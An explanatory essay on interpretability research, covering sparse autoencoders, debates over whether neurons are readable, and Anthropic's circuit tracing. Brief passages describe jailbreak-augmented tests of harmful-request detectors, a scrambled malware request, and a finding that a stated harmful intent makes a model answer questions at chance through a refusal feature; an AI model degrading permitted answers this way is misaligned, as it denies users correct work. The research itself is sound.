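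The same autoencoder scored 98.2% on another common measure, which compares the damage it does with the damage from setting all the activations at that point to zero. Zeroing them practically destroys the model, so an autoencoder can score well and still do a lot of damage. A commenter on *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform* gives an example. If the model's normal loss is 2, its loss with the autoencoder is 3, and its loss with zeroed activations is 13, the autoencoder recovers 10 of the 11 points, or about 91%, even though the model has become much worse. The interpretability researcher Lucius Bushnaq guesses that most autoencoders reduce a model to the level of one trained with between 1% and 10% of the computing power, or less. That is the damage from one autoencoder at one layer, and following a calculation through the model requires several.

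Sharkey and colleagues report that much of the autoencoders' error can be predicted from the original activations, so the error is not just noise and the autoencoders may systematically miss certain kinds of structure. Bigger dictionaries reduce the error but take a lot of compute to train, and many of their entries may never activate. About 65% of the features in the largest dictionary for Claude 3 Sonnet were dead in this sense, although Gao and colleagues got the share of dead features down to 7% with a better training method. Reducing the error is also not enough to explain the network, because a dictionary with a separate entry for every activation it has seen would make no errors but explain nothing.

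Favouring short lists can also distort the entries. A dictionary might contain a feature for words that begin with "e" and another for "elephant". Since using only the "elephant" feature gives a shorter list than using both, the "e" feature may stop responding to "elephant", and a researcher who relied on it would miss that word. As a dictionary grows, a feature for cats may also split into features for Siamese, Persian and other breeds. Researchers disagree about whether splitting is a problem.

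### Google DeepMind's practical tests

A dictionary with gaps might still be useful. In 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested this by trying to recognise harmful requests from a model's activations. They made the task difficult by adding jailbreaks (texts designed to make a model ignore its rules) to some harmful requests. They also disguised harmless requests as harmful, for example by asking only how many words a dangerous-sounding text contained. The final test used jailbreaks and disguises that had not appeared in training.

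The competing method was a linear probe, a weighted sum of all the activations, fitted to labelled examples. McGrath and colleagues had used similar formulas to look for chess concepts in AlphaZero. Smith and colleagues expected the autoencoder to do well on unfamiliar jailbreaks, because a detector built from a few meaningful features should be less likely to depend on accidental patterns in the examples. The results were disappointing:

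- The linear probe was almost perfect, even on the unfamiliar jailbreaks.
- A detector that used a single feature from the dictionary couldn't even fit the training examples.
- One with about 20 features fitted them but did distinctly worse on the unfamiliar jailbreaks.
- A linear probe on the rebuilt activations also did significantly worse there, so the autoencoder had probably discarded relevant information.

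Training the autoencoder further on chat conversations closed only about half the gap to the linear probe. Smith and colleagues do not know why the autoencoder failed. It may have missed the model's concept of harmful intent. Or the model may have no single concept of harmful intent, in which case the linear probe combines many concepts and the autoencoder is working as intended.

The autoencoder did reveal that the harmful and harmless examples differed in their formatting, such as whether they ended in brackets, so a detector could have told them apart without detecting harm. But Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) found in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* that simpler methods could expose such problems about as well.

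DeepMind's team then gave autoencoders a lower priority. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, published in December 2025, the team still calls them a powerful tool for discovering things nobody was looking for, such as internal signals for whether a model knows facts about a particular person or thing. But researchers who already know what they want to find do better to collect labelled examples of it. This division seems fair, but it falls well short of the original hope of producing a readable version of any activation.

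### Whose structure the dictionary shows

An autoencoder is itself a trained network, so its dictionary may reflect its own training rather than the concepts of the model it is supposed to explain. For example, the stored pair for the Korean recipe is (0.5, 0.87), which the autoencoder can rebuild as 1 × Korean + 1 × recipe, with a penalty of 2λ. If it has a spare entry, it can reduce the penalty to λ by pointing that entry at (0.5, 0.87). The dictionary would then list "Korean recipe" as a concept, even if the model never uses the combination as a single concept.

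Good reconstruction doesn't rule this out. *StefanHex's Shortform* describes a test of K-means clustering, which sorts activations into groups and replaces each activation with its group's average. This method assumes nothing about overlapping features, yet it accounted for 72–87% of the variation in the activations, about as much as basic autoencoders do.

Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, tested four types of autoencoder on artificial activations made from features they had chosen, so they knew which features the autoencoders should find. They used 3,200 features in 100 dimensions, with about 20 active at a time. When all features were equally common, three of the types accounted for about 67% of the variation but found almost none of the features, and one of them recovered only 3. The fourth type, which keeps a fixed number of the largest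 entries, recovered 99.9%. When some features were much more common than others, as seems likely in language, the fourth type recovered 43% and the others 7–9%, nearly all of them the most common features.

The researchers then turned to real language models, where nobody knows the right answer. They compared ordinary autoencoders with versions in which they had fixed some parts at random values or kept them close to random values. Across several designs, the scores were similar:

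| Test | Ordinary training | Random constraints |
|---|---|---|
| Rebuilding the activations | 0.85 | 0.79 |
| Features that have a clear description | 0.90 | 0.87 |
| Single features that match known concepts | 0.72 | 0.69 |
| Targeted changes to the model's behaviour | 0.72 | 0.73 |

These results resemble one from 2013, when images chosen with random directions looked as meaningful as those chosen with neurons. They show that the usual tests are too easy to pass, but they don't mean that the dictionaries are random. In the mildest version, each direction could move away from its random start until its overlap with that start fell to 0.8. Such a direction can combine 0.8 of the random direction with 0.6 of another at right angles to it, since 0.8² + 0.6² = 1. In a model with 2,304 dimensions, training has plenty of freedom to put something real into that second part.

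Bricken and colleagues had anticipated part of the objection. Their autoencoder received only the model's activations, never its outputs, so when switching off the Arabic feature made the model worse at predicting Arabic text, this was evidence that the feature was not just a product of the autoencoder. They also trained a second model on the same data from a different random start, and its dictionary contained a feature whose activity correlated at 0.91 with that of the Arabic one. The shared data could partly explain this match, but the data alone could not explain the effect on predictions.

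The evidence is good for an individual feature like this one, but much weaker for the claim that a dictionary is a complete list of a model's concepts. Researchers can check features one at a time. To check the whole dictionary, they would need a list of the model's true concepts, which they don't have for a real model.

### Circles, curves and clashing dictionaries

Some of a model's concepts may be curves in the space of activations rather than single directions. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (2026) studied concepts whose values form such a curve, such as weekdays, colours and temperatures. The researchers calculated the average activation for values such as "Wednesday" and gradually moved the model's activations from one average to another. In tasks such as naming a colour or describing a temperature, the model's answers changed smoothly along the way. This suggests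 that the model uses the curve and not just the separate points on it.

A dictionary of separate directions could miss the order of the numbers in the modular addition networks, which add by rotating around a circle. For the 12-hour version, the dictionary might contain an accurate entry for each hour without showing that 8 comes after 7, and the method depends on that order. Researchers could recover the order by studying how the entries lie relative to each other, but the autoencoder doesn't do this.

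A direction's effect can also change with the strength of the feature it represents. *Interpreting Neural Networks through the Polytope Lens* (2022) points out that strengthening a feature may switch neurons in later layers on or off. Doubling the feature's strength may therefore not simply double its effect, so a label for the direction alone is incomplete.

Bushnaq describes a problem that would remain even if every feature were a direction in the model's activation space. In the example, a model stores 1,000 animals in a space of 50 dimensions, one for each attribute, such as size or furriness. Circuits that look up facts about elephants use the elephant direction, while circuits that predict who might have an allergic reaction use the furriness direction. A dictionary of animals makes the elephant calculation look simple, but it splits the allergy calculation into as many as 1,000 small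 connections. With a dictionary of attributes, the allergy calculation looks simple and the elephant one looks complicated. Combining the two dictionaries doesn't help, because each already accounts for the full activations, so using both would count everything twice.

The example is hypothetical, and commenters on the post objected that the attributes are the real features and the animals are merely combinations of them. But it illustrates a plausible reason why even a perfect autoencoder could fail. Bushnaq proposes starting from the weights instead, splitting them into simple circuits and then checking which directions each circuit takes as input. In June 2026, Bushnaq published a post on fine-tuning models with one such method, parameter decomposition.

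### Tangled storage in late 2026

Superposition certainly occurs in toy models, where researchers can see the direction that represents each concept. In large language models it remains a hypothesis, and Sharkey and colleagues consider it unclear whether the hypothesis is fundamentally true or only useful. The Arabic feature is strong evidence that at least some concepts are spread across many neurons, but training can also produce polysemantic neurons without superposition. Since October 2026, researchers have also disputed whether single neurons are as hard to interpret as this view assumes.

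Storing many concepts in the same neurons probably explains why attempts to label individual neurons often fail. It is less convincing as the main source of opacity, because even separated concepts would be too numerous to examine easily. If 300 features are active for each token, a 300-token answer involves 90,000 active features at a single layer.

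## The view that neurons are readable and were misinterpreted

Some of the best-known examples of neurons that mix unrelated concepts came from a small group of researchers at OpenAI. One of them, Nick Cammarata, now thinks they misread their evidence. He argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026) that most neurons in modern networks are readable as they are. He blames the apparent mixing on old network designs and weak research tools. If he is right, researchers can study a network's own parts without first training a sparse autoencoder to separate the concepts.

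Cammarata calls this a working hypothesis. He works at Goodfire, a company that sells interpretability tools and would benefit if more people thought networks were readable. The Information's *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman's Eye* reports that OpenAI has held talks with Goodfire about a possible acquisition or partnership. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, was particularly interested in Cammarata's work. These commercial interests make evidence from outside the company especially valuable, and there is some both for and against the hypothesis.

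### Cats, cars and dogs

According to the explainer *God Help Us, Let's Try To Understand AI Monosemanticity*, one neuron in InceptionV1, an early image network, responds to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs. In *Zoom In* (2020), Olah, Cammarata and colleagues treated neurons like this as a serious obstacle because the combination seemed arbitrary.

Cammarata now thinks the neuron responds to a V shape that cats and cars have in common, according to Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026), which summarizes an article from *MIT Technology Review*. If he is right, the combination isn't arbitrary and helps show what the neuron detects. Researchers could test this with other pictures. A V made of folded paper should activate the neuron, and a cat photographed from an angle that hides the V should not. The V shape would also have to account for the neuron's response to cat legs.

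Cammarata has also changed his mind about a circuit that he and Chris Olah found in 2019, in which a car feature seemed to spread into a set of unrelated dog neurons. They took this for superposition, thinking that the network stored the car in the dog neurons, where it would cause little confusion, so that later neurons could recover it from the combination. Cammarata now says that no later neuron uses that combination, so there is little reason to think the dog neurons store the car. As far as he knows, nobody has published a second circuit of this kind.

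Losing this example weakens the case for superposition in real networks but does not refute it. The LessWrong post *superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* points out that superposition is one possible explanation for the polysemantic neurons researchers observe, and Cammarata offers a different one.

### Retraining an old image network

When researchers first studied InceptionV1, they found almost no interpretable neurons in its last layer. Cammarata retrained the network at the same size and on the same data, but with design improvements that engineers have since introduced to help deep layers learn. He reports that 99–100% of the neurons in that layer are now easy to interpret. He concludes that faults in the original design had caused the late layers to "overflow".

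Cammarata also trained versions across a 300-fold range of sizes. If networks combine unrelated concepts in one neuron when they run short of neurons, the smallest versions should have the most arbitrary mixtures. He found that their neurons represented broader concepts instead. A small version might have one neuron for all cars, while a large one has separate neurons for different kinds. This is probably his best evidence against superposition in image networks, because the two explanations predict different results.

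The retrained network shows that a network of that size can have readable neurons, but not whether the neurons in the original network, which researchers struggled with, were readable too. To find out, Cammarata also retrained the original design and followed its least readable neurons as they developed. He reports that they had come to respond to related things rather than random mixtures. "Easy to interpret" is his own judgement, though he has put the improved network online for others to browse.

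*Neuron-Based Explanations of Neural Networks Sacrifice Completeness and Interpretability* examined AlexNet, the network in which random directions had looked as meaningful as neurons. It found that explanations based on neurons captured less of what the network does, and were harder to understand, than explanations based on principal components, the directions along which the activations vary most. Cammarata could attribute this to AlexNet's design, since the network is even older than InceptionV1, but he would find the same result in a modern network much harder to explain.

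### How a neuron branches out

Cammarata attributes most of the remaining mixtures to what he calls recursive generalization. During training, a neuron that responds to one thing starts to respond to something closely related, then to something related to that. One neuron first responded to the letters "iy", later also to "diy", and eventually to the phrase "do it yourself", which does not contain "iy".

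A researcher who saw only the finished neuron might call it polysemantic, because a pair of letters has no obvious connection to a phrase about home repairs, but someone who had watched it during training could see how each step led to the next. Cammarata had worked on a 2021 paper that suggested this idea but had not yet followed neurons through training.

The explanation could easily become too flexible, because almost any two things can be connected through enough intermediate steps. Rivers have banks, banks make loans, and loans pay for cars, so a neuron that responded to rivers and cars could look like a sensible branching. The training record can be used to check this. If recursive generalization is right, the neuron should have responded to banks and loans before cars. If it went straight from rivers to cars, that would be evidence against the idea.

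Even when a neuron's responses have a sensible history, explaining a particular output still takes some work. For example, an engineer who finds the "do it yourself" neuron active still has to check whether the text contained the phrase or just the letters.

### Ninety per cent of poles

For language models, Cammarata counts "poles" rather than neurons. inneratom-ai (2026), in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, defines a pole as one sign of a neuron's activation, so each neuron has a positive and a negative pole. A ReLU neuron has no negative pole, because its activation never falls below zero. Neurons in many recent models, including Alibaba's Qwen models, work differently. Each calculates two weighted sums, called the gate and the up value, and combines them:

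activation = SiLU(gate) × up, where SiLU(g) = g / (1 + e⁻ᵍ)

SiLU is a smooth relative of ReLU. It leaves large positive numbers almost unchanged and brings large negative ones close to zero.

| Gate | Up | SiLU(gate) | Activation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2 | 2.86 | 5.72 |
| 3 | −2 | 2.86 | −5.72 |
| −3 | 2 | −0.14 | −0.28 |
| −3 | −2 | −0.14 | 0.28 |

The neuron is strongly active only when the gate is well above zero, and the up value then determines the sign of its activation. The model multiplies the neuron's fixed vector by the activation and adds the result to the running vector. A strong negative activation therefore has the opposite direct effect to a strong positive one, and the two can occur in quite different texts.

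In preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B, Cammarata estimates that about 90% of poles have one main job, often with small related offshoots. About 7% have two related jobs, and he and his colleagues do not yet understand the remaining 2–4%. He reports similar results for models with trillions of parameters.

Earlier figures were far lower. In 2023, an OpenAI project that Cammarata had started found about 1.7% of neurons interpretable, even by its most generous measure. That year Bricken and colleagues scored neurons in their small model on a scale from 0 to 14, and the median neuron got 0, meaning the rater could form no hypothesis about it.

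The 1.7% and 90% figures measure different things. In the 2023 project, GPT-4 wrote descriptions of neurons in the much older GPT-2, and the researchers scored each description by how well it predicted the neuron's activations. A neuron can have one recognisable job and still get a low score if the description is vague or the activations vary in strength for unknown reasons. Counting poles instead of neurons also raises the percentage. If 90% of poles have one job, and a neuron's two poles are independent, then 81% of neurons have one job at each pole, though the two jobs could be different.

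Cammarata warns against taking the 90% too literally. The figure depends on what counts as one thing and on how many weak activations the auditor includes. One neuron, for example, responds strongly to the Titanic and weakly to other voyages, steam engines and other technology of the period. The audit also contains errors that count against his view. It listed some of the Titanic neuron's activations as unrelated because the auditing tool checked only the preceding text, when the neuron was often detecting that the word "boat" came next. When he examined small samples more closely and counted only strong activations, about 97% of poles were free of arbitrary mixtures.

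### Neuron circuits at Transluce

Ignoring weak activations is reasonable only if the model hardly depends on them. Researchers at the AI lab Transluce published evidence about this in November 2025, eleven months before Cammarata's essay. The later conference version, *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026), tests how many neurons a language model needs for a simple grammatical task.

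Proponents of this view think earlier comparisons were biased against neurons. A block of neurons calculates one activation per neuron, then combines them into an update to the running vector, in which each number is a weighted sum of all the block's activations. Researchers who compared neurons with autoencoder features had often used the numbers in this update. Using the activations instead made the circuits about 100 times smaller.

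The task was to match a verb to its subject, as in "The parents are" and "The parent is". Arora and colleagues used Llama 3.1 8B, an open-weight model from Meta with about 459,000 neurons. They estimated how much each neuron contributed to the model's preference for the correct verb, kept the neurons that contributed most and set the rest to their average activations. About 200 neurons were enough to preserve almost all of the preference. When the researchers set only those neurons to their averages, the preference nearly disappeared. Circuits made of autoencoder features were no smaller.

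A small circuit could still consist of unreadable neurons, so Arora and colleagues also examined what the neurons in a circuit respond to. They asked the model for the capital of the state containing Dallas. An automatic search found 257 neurons that contributed to the answer, Austin. The researchers picked 23 of these that had especially meaningful descriptions and sorted them into six groups, such as "Texas" and "say a capital". When they weakened the "Texas" group, the model named the capitals of other states instead. Changing a group's strength altered the model's top answer for every group except "state".

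They then tested a single "say a capital" neuron on 50 such questions. Changing its activation made the model answer with the state instead of the capital in most cases. This is strong evidence that some neurons have a readable effect. But the researchers had chosen the 23 neurons for their clear descriptions, so the experiment provides little evidence about how readable the other 234 are. Arora and colleagues also acknowledge that a reasonably complete circuit still has too many neurons for a person to interpret easily.

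### Goodfire's tests on Qwen

Tigges, Kowal and colleagues published *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, the technical companion to Cammarata's essay, in November 2026. They studied Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model. In such models, engineers divide the neurons of each layer into groups called experts, and a small component called the router picks a few experts for each token.

In every layer, the researchers kept only the strongest 320 of the 4,096 neurons in the chosen experts and set the other 92.2% to zero. The loss rose by 2.9%. For example, a loss of 2 would have risen to 2.058, typically lowering the probability the model gave to the right token by about 6%.

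This is a fairly demanding test of whether weak activations matter, because it removed them from all layers at once. But the average could hide serious damage on rare or difficult tasks. The researchers also left the shared expert in each layer, which is active for every token, untouched. inneratom-ai calculates that, with the shared expert included, the model kept about 18% of its active neurons rather than 7.8%. Ranking all active neurons together lowers the share to 12% for the same rise in loss.

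The result also doesn't show that the remaining neurons are readable, since a neuron could be strongly active on very few tokens that have nothing in common. Tigges and colleagues therefore traced which earlier components drove each neuron and which later ones used its output, then grouped strong activations with similar connections into "modes". Most neurons had a single mode or one far more important than the rest. For example, a neuron for Colorado also had a rare mode for tornadoes.

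Counting modes avoids some arguments about whether two topics are similar enough to be treated as one, but two unrelated topics that reach a neuron through the same connections would count as a single mode. Tigges and colleagues accept that some neurons are genuinely polysemantic.

AI agents then experimented on neurons and wrote short descriptions of them. Another model used each description to predict whether the neuron would fire in a passage of text, and was right 95% of the time when the alternatives were random passages. This is an easy test. For example, few random passages relate to Colorado, so even the vague description "places in the western United States" might do well for a neuron that responds to Colorado. Passages about Utah or Denver would be more informative.

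Accuracy of 95% can also be less useful than it sounds. Suppose a neuron fires in one passage out of 1,000, and the predictions are right 95% of the time both when it fires and when it doesn't. Among 100,000 passages, the model would pick out 95 of the 100 in which the neuron fired. But it would also pick out 4,995 in which the neuron hadn't fired, so fewer than 2% of its positive predictions would be right.

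A harder test required the description to predict how strongly the neuron fires on each token. The researchers switched the neuron off and replaced its strong activations with the predicted ones. This undid 73% of the damage that perfect predictions could have undone. If switching off the neuron raised the loss by 10 units, and perfect predictions could undo 8 of them, the actual predictions would undo about 5.8. The score is good evidence that the descriptions capture much of what the neurons do when they are strongly active. But the test replaced one neuron at a time, and the errors might build up if thousands were replaced at once.

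The agents also used the descriptions to write texts that activated neurons more strongly than anything in a collection of 10 billion tokens. This would be hard without knowing what activates the neuron. But a neuron that responds to two unrelated things would pass this test even if its description mentioned only one.

### What a neuron adds to the text

Many studies label a neuron by the texts that activate it. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, also looked at what the neuron contributes to the model's output. They did this work in a fellowship programme at Anthropic, so some of the support for the view that neurons are readable comes from outside Goodfire.

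One neuron in a version of Llama 3.1 8B makes the word "John" more likely both in prompts about the password-cracking tool John the Ripper and in prompts about the author of the Gospel of John. The two topics are otherwise unrelated, and the existing automatic description of the neuron does not explain this connection.

Shone and Dunlap found that neurons added two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. This is encouraging, but a neuron can pass this test more easily than a test of whether it always means the same thing. A neuron's direct contribution can also vary less than the texts that activate it, because the neuron always adds the same vector, with only its strength and sign changing.

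They also looked at how models recall facts. They usually had to change many neurons to make a model get a fact wrong, which fits the older view that knowledge is spread out, but those neurons generally stood for concepts related to the fact. Bricken and colleagues' Arabic feature also involved at least 27 neurons, but a concept can be spread over many neurons even if each of them is readable. People then need to know how the neurons combine.

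In practical uses, neurons have given results similar to those for autoencoders. Shone and Dunlap (2026) found in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* that neurons generally detected harmful text better than a keyword search but usually worse than classifiers trained on labelled examples. Neurons worked about as well as trained methods for changing a model's behaviour, and they helped an auditor find hidden behaviours in fine-tuned models.

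### A smaller share but a larger number

Goodfire's figure for weak activations came from one model. inneratom-ai repeated the measurement on 23 open models with between 270 million and 35 billion parameters. For each model, inneratom-ai fixed the allowed rise in loss at 2.9% and found how many neurons had to be kept per token.

In all four families of dense models, meaning models without separate experts, the share of neurons needed fell as the models grew. In Google's Gemma 3 family, it dropped from 37.9% to 21.5%. But the largest Gemma 3 model has 36 times as many neurons as the smallest, so the number it needs is about 20 times as high. The number also rose in the other families:

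| Family | Parameters | Neurons needed per token | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270 million to 27 billion | 14,000 to 286,000 | 20.5 times |
| Qwen3 | 0.6 to 14 billion | 31,000 to 187,000 | 6.1 times |
| OLMo | 1 to 7 billion | 45,000 to 105,000 | 2.3 times |
| Granite | 2 to 8 billion | 121,000 to 170,000 | 1.4 times |

A person who spent one second on each of the 286,000 neurons would need more than three days for a single token. That is much faster than doing all the arithmetic by hand, which would take 1,711 years, but still too slow for anyone to explain a long answer.

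*LLMs are not already clean* claims more in its title than these numbers can establish. They measure how many neurons a model uses, while Cammarata's main claim is about whether each neuron makes sense. All 286,000 could be readable, in which case the problem would be the model's size, and Cammarata's work would have removed a different obstacle.

inneratom-ai also raises a doubt about the neurons in mixture-of-experts models, which look unusually selective. If the router sends an expert mostly one kind of token, its neurons may look specialised simply because they never receive anything else. In two such models, inneratom-ai sorted the tokens with a standard clustering method instead of the router, and the neurons looked almost as selective. So much of the apparent order in these two models comes from the sorting. inneratom-ai has not yet checked Goodfire's model, where the choice of expert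 depends much less on which token it is.

### A crowded vector between readable neurons

Linsefors (2026), in *I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, expects something like superposition in a transformer's running vector, but not in its neurons ("MLP" is the technical name for a block of neurons). She limits this expectation to well-trained models at or near full capacity, since a network with spare capacity does not need to compress anything.

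She thinks the running vector needs compression much more. In Llama 3.1 8B, the vector has 4,096 entries, and 32 layers of 14,336 neurons each add their results to it, so there are 112 neurons for every entry.

Another of Linsefors's reasons is that superposition everywhere would cause too much interference. In a space of 4,096 dimensions, two random directions typically overlap by about 1/√4,096, or 1/64. If 256 other features are active at equal strength, their combined interference is typically √256/64, or a quarter of the strength of a real signal. Neurons could ignore most interference of that size. But if the neurons also stored overlapping features, every layer would add more interference. A model could use some of its capacity to correct the errors, but she thinks this would probably not be worthwhile.

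She also cites VPD, a method published by Goodfire for splitting a model's weights into simpler parts. It found fewer active parts than neurons in the blocks of neurons, but under superposition we would expect more. The result is evidence against superposition only if VPD found all the parts.

If Linsefors is right, autoencoders trained on the running vector could still be useful even though neurons need no untangling. But someone who knew what every neuron did might draw the wrong conclusions about how neurons work together. Turner, Wu and Batson (2026) explain in *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* that the parts of a model communicate through the running vector, which has too few dimensions to keep all their signals separate. Two parts that are never active together can therefore appear to have a strong connection, just because their directions overlap.

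Turner and colleagues at Anthropic published this two months before Cammarata's essay and treated neurons as polysemantic. They say their point about connections would hold even for a perfect set of features, so it does not depend on neurons being polysemantic.

### Reactions to the essay

Some researchers were enthusiastic about the essay. According to *Media Monitor*, one called it the most important AI paper of the year. Others quoted in the *MIT Technology Review* article were much less impressed. Chris Potts of Stanford University dismissed it as little more than a hunch that leaves the underlying problems as hard as they were. His complaint that it is a hunch has less force now, because Tigges and colleagues published their measurements three weeks after the article appeared on 19 October.

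Jacob Hilton, who works at the Alignment Research Center, estimated that researchers understand less than 0.01% of how the leading models work. He also objected that the essay gives the public an unrealistic picture of the field. His figure and Cammarata's 90% could both be right, because knowing that a neuron responds to Colorado is a small part of understanding how the model produces and uses that response. There is no agreed measure of understanding, so Hilton's figure is best taken as a judgement of how much work remains.

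Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind called the work interesting but not a significant update to the big picture of interpretability. He had less reason than most to change course, because his team had already given up ambitious reverse-engineering in favour of solving particular safety problems, as *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* explains. For those problems, it matters less whether the best units are neurons or something else.

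Cammarata has conceded that some readers took his claims too far. He told the magazine that the news is not a full solution and that it is still unclear how much combinations of neurons matter.

### A blind test

Experiments can resolve the disagreement about single neurons. inneratom-ai has announced a labelling study of the 90% claim. A convincing version would cover many models, choose the neurons at random and define "one job" in advance. It would also include activations of different strengths, since a neuron's strongest activations are the easiest to summarise.

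The labellers should not know where their examples come from. Some sets should come from a single pole, some from random directions, which Tigges and colleagues also used as a comparison, and some should mix examples from two unrelated poles. The mixed sets would show how easily people, or the language models that now do much of the labelling, invent a common theme.

A sample of 400 randomly chosen poles from a model would be large enough, since an estimate of 90% would have a margin of error of about three percentage points. Most of the uncertainty comes from what labellers accept as a single job. If they found a single job for 90% of the real poles and 80% of the secret combinations, the 90% would mean very little. If they found one for 90% of the real poles but only 10% of the combinations, it would be hard to argue that most neurons are arbitrary mixtures.

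## Whether readable parts add up to an explanation of a decision

Suppose the blind test came out well and every neuron in the bank's network had an accurate label. An engineer looks up a rejected application and finds that the neurons for a low income, a recent move and a repaid loan were all active. She still doesn't know why the network rejected the applicant. The low income may have been enough, or it may have mattered only in combination with the move, and the repaid loan may have made no difference. To explain the rejection, she also needs to know how the active neurons affected each other and the output.

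Optimists think that once the parts are readable, explaining a decision becomes possible with patient work. *Interpretability Dreams* (Olah, 2023) presents the effort to resolve superposition as a foundation for larger goals. Ayonrinde and Jaburi argue in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* that neural networks contain implicit explanations, which researchers can extract and understand.

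Doubters think the explanation lies in the interactions between features, and that there are too many to summarise. If 300 features are active in each of two layers, there are 90,000 possible connections between them for a single token. Anthropic's work on circuit tracing is a good test of both positions because Anthropic tried to follow those connections through a commercial model.

### How circuit tracing works

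In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) tried to find the steps a model takes between a prompt and a single output token. They studied a small 18-layer model and Claude 3.5 Haiku, then Anthropic's lightweight commercial model.

They first train a cross-layer transcoder, a readable substitute for the model's blocks of neurons. A transcoder learns to produce a block's output from the block's input, whereas a sparse autoencoder rebuilds its own input. Each transcoder feature reads the running vector at one layer and can contribute to the output of that layer and all later ones. Haiku's largest transcoder had 30 million features, and about 235 of them were active for a typical token.

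The substitute makes errors, and these build up from layer to layer. For each prompt, the researchers therefore add the difference between the neurons' output and the features' output as a correction. They also hold the attention patterns at their values from the original model. The substitute gives exactly the same output as the original model for that prompt only because of these changes.

With attention fixed, the input to each feature is a simple sum. Every earlier feature contributes its activation times a weight, and the tokens and corrections contribute too. With invented numbers, the inputs to a feature that makes the model say "Austin" might look like this:

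| Source | Activation | Weight | Contribution | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Texas" | 4 | 0.2 | 0.8 | 40% |
| "say a capital" | 2 | 0.4 | 0.8 | 40% |
| "Dallas" | 2 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 10% |
| correction | – | – | 0.2 | 10% |

"Dallas" may also contribute indirectly. If it supplies 75% of the input to "Texas", it contributes another 0.75 × 40% = 30% by that route, for a total of 40%. The researchers score how much each part matters by adding up its contributions along all routes to the output, ignoring whether each is positive or negative.

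Even a short prompt can produce a graph with millions of connections, so the researchers keep only the parts with the highest scores. Ameisen and colleagues give figures for a prompt that asks the model to complete an acronym:

| Parts kept | Completeness score |
|---|---|
| 236 | 0.87 |
| 137 | 0.83 |
| 55 | 0.70 |
| 27 | 0.58 |

The score measures how much of the input to the important parts comes from other parts in the graph, rather than from corrections or parts the researchers have removed. The researchers then group features with related meanings by hand. Finally, because the graph describes the replacement model, they change the same features in the original model and check whether the effects match the graph.

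### The capital of the state containing Dallas

Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, gave Haiku the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", and it completed it with "Austin". The model might have worked out that Dallas is in Texas and then recalled the capital of Texas, or it might have memorised a similar sentence from its training data.

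In the graph, features for Dallas activated features for Texas, and features for the word "capital" activated features for saying a capital. Both routes led to features for saying "Austin". When the researchers suppressed the Dallas features in the original model, the Texas features became weaker, the features for saying a capital barely changed, and the model named other state capitals. When they suppressed the features for saying a capital, the model gave answers that weren't capitals.

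They then ran the same prompt with Oakland in place of Dallas and found features for California. When they suppressed the Texas features in the Dallas prompt and activated the California ones, the model answered "Sacramento", the capital of California. A memorised link between Dallas and Austin could not produce that answer, so this is strong evidence for the step through Texas. The neurons that Arora and colleagues studied in Llama behaved similarly, which suggests that the step is not just a product of the transcoder.

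But the graph also contained direct connections from Dallas to Austin, so the model seems to have used the shortcut as well. "Because Dallas is in Texas and Austin is the capital of Texas" is therefore a true but incomplete explanation of the answer. Lindsey and colleagues also found a feature that made the model less likely to say "Austin" just when that was the likely next word. They suspect that such features regulate the model's confidence, but are unsure exactly what these features do or why they are so common.

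Labels are only a rough guide to what a feature does in a particular calculation. One of the Texas features responded to law and government in Texas, which had little to do with finding the capital. The engineer at the bank would have the same problem, since even with an accurate label she would know what a neuron responds to in general but not which part of that meaning mattered for this applicant.

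### What the graphs leave out

Lindsey and colleagues estimate that they gained satisfying insight from their graphs for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. The examples they published are successes, and they say that even these reveal only a small fraction of the model's mechanisms. Their most consistent finding was "massive complexity", even in relatively simple contexts.

The corrections hide part of this complexity. Without them, the best replacement for the 18-layer model predicted the same most likely next token as the original for only 50% of prompts. These prompts were harder to predict than ordinary text because the researchers had left out those where the original was at least 80% confident. They report an average reconstruction error of 21.7% for Haiku and 11.5% for the 18-layer model.

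A correction has no readable meaning, and the graph does not show where it comes from. In one example, a user scrambled the spelling of a request for malware, and the model refused it. The graph for the scrambled words consisted almost entirely of corrections, so the researchers could not trace how the model had recognised the request.

Fixing the attention patterns leaves a different gap in the explanation. Given "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt", a model will probably continue with "Sally". The graph shows that the earlier "Sally" led to this answer, but not that the model attended to that word because it followed "Aunt". Similarly, the graph for a multiple-choice question about the year the Second World War ended did not explain how the model identified 1945 as the right answer.

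Later work shows that researchers can sometimes fill this gap. Goel, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *Circuits Updates*, gave Haiku 129 questions with two possible answers each, and it answered all of them correctly. When they added a statement that the user intended harm, accuracy fell to 48.1%, about what guessing would achieve. Features for detecting harm interacted with a refusal feature and turned the model's attention away from the correct answer. Suppressing the refusal feature raised accuracy to 93%. Goel and colleagues describe this work as preliminary, but it is encouraging for the optimists because a single feature accounts for most of the mistakes.

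Inactive features can matter too. Haiku has features for being unable to answer a question, which are active by default and suppressed by familiar names. The model answers a question about Michael Jordan partly because these features are inactive, but a graph of active features leaves them out. The researchers discovered their role by comparing Jordan with an invented person, Michael Batkin. To choose that comparison, they already needed some idea of what to look for, which is hard to get when there are tens of millions of inactive features.

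### Whether the replacement works like the model

Ameisen and colleagues compared the graph's estimate of how strongly one feature influences another with the effect of switching off the first feature in the original model. The correlation was 0.72, where 1 would mean a perfect ranking of the effects. When they disturbed the replacement model and the original in the same way, their responses were fairly similar one layer later, but the differences grew considerably over further layers. The graphs are therefore more reliable for short chains of influence than for long ones.

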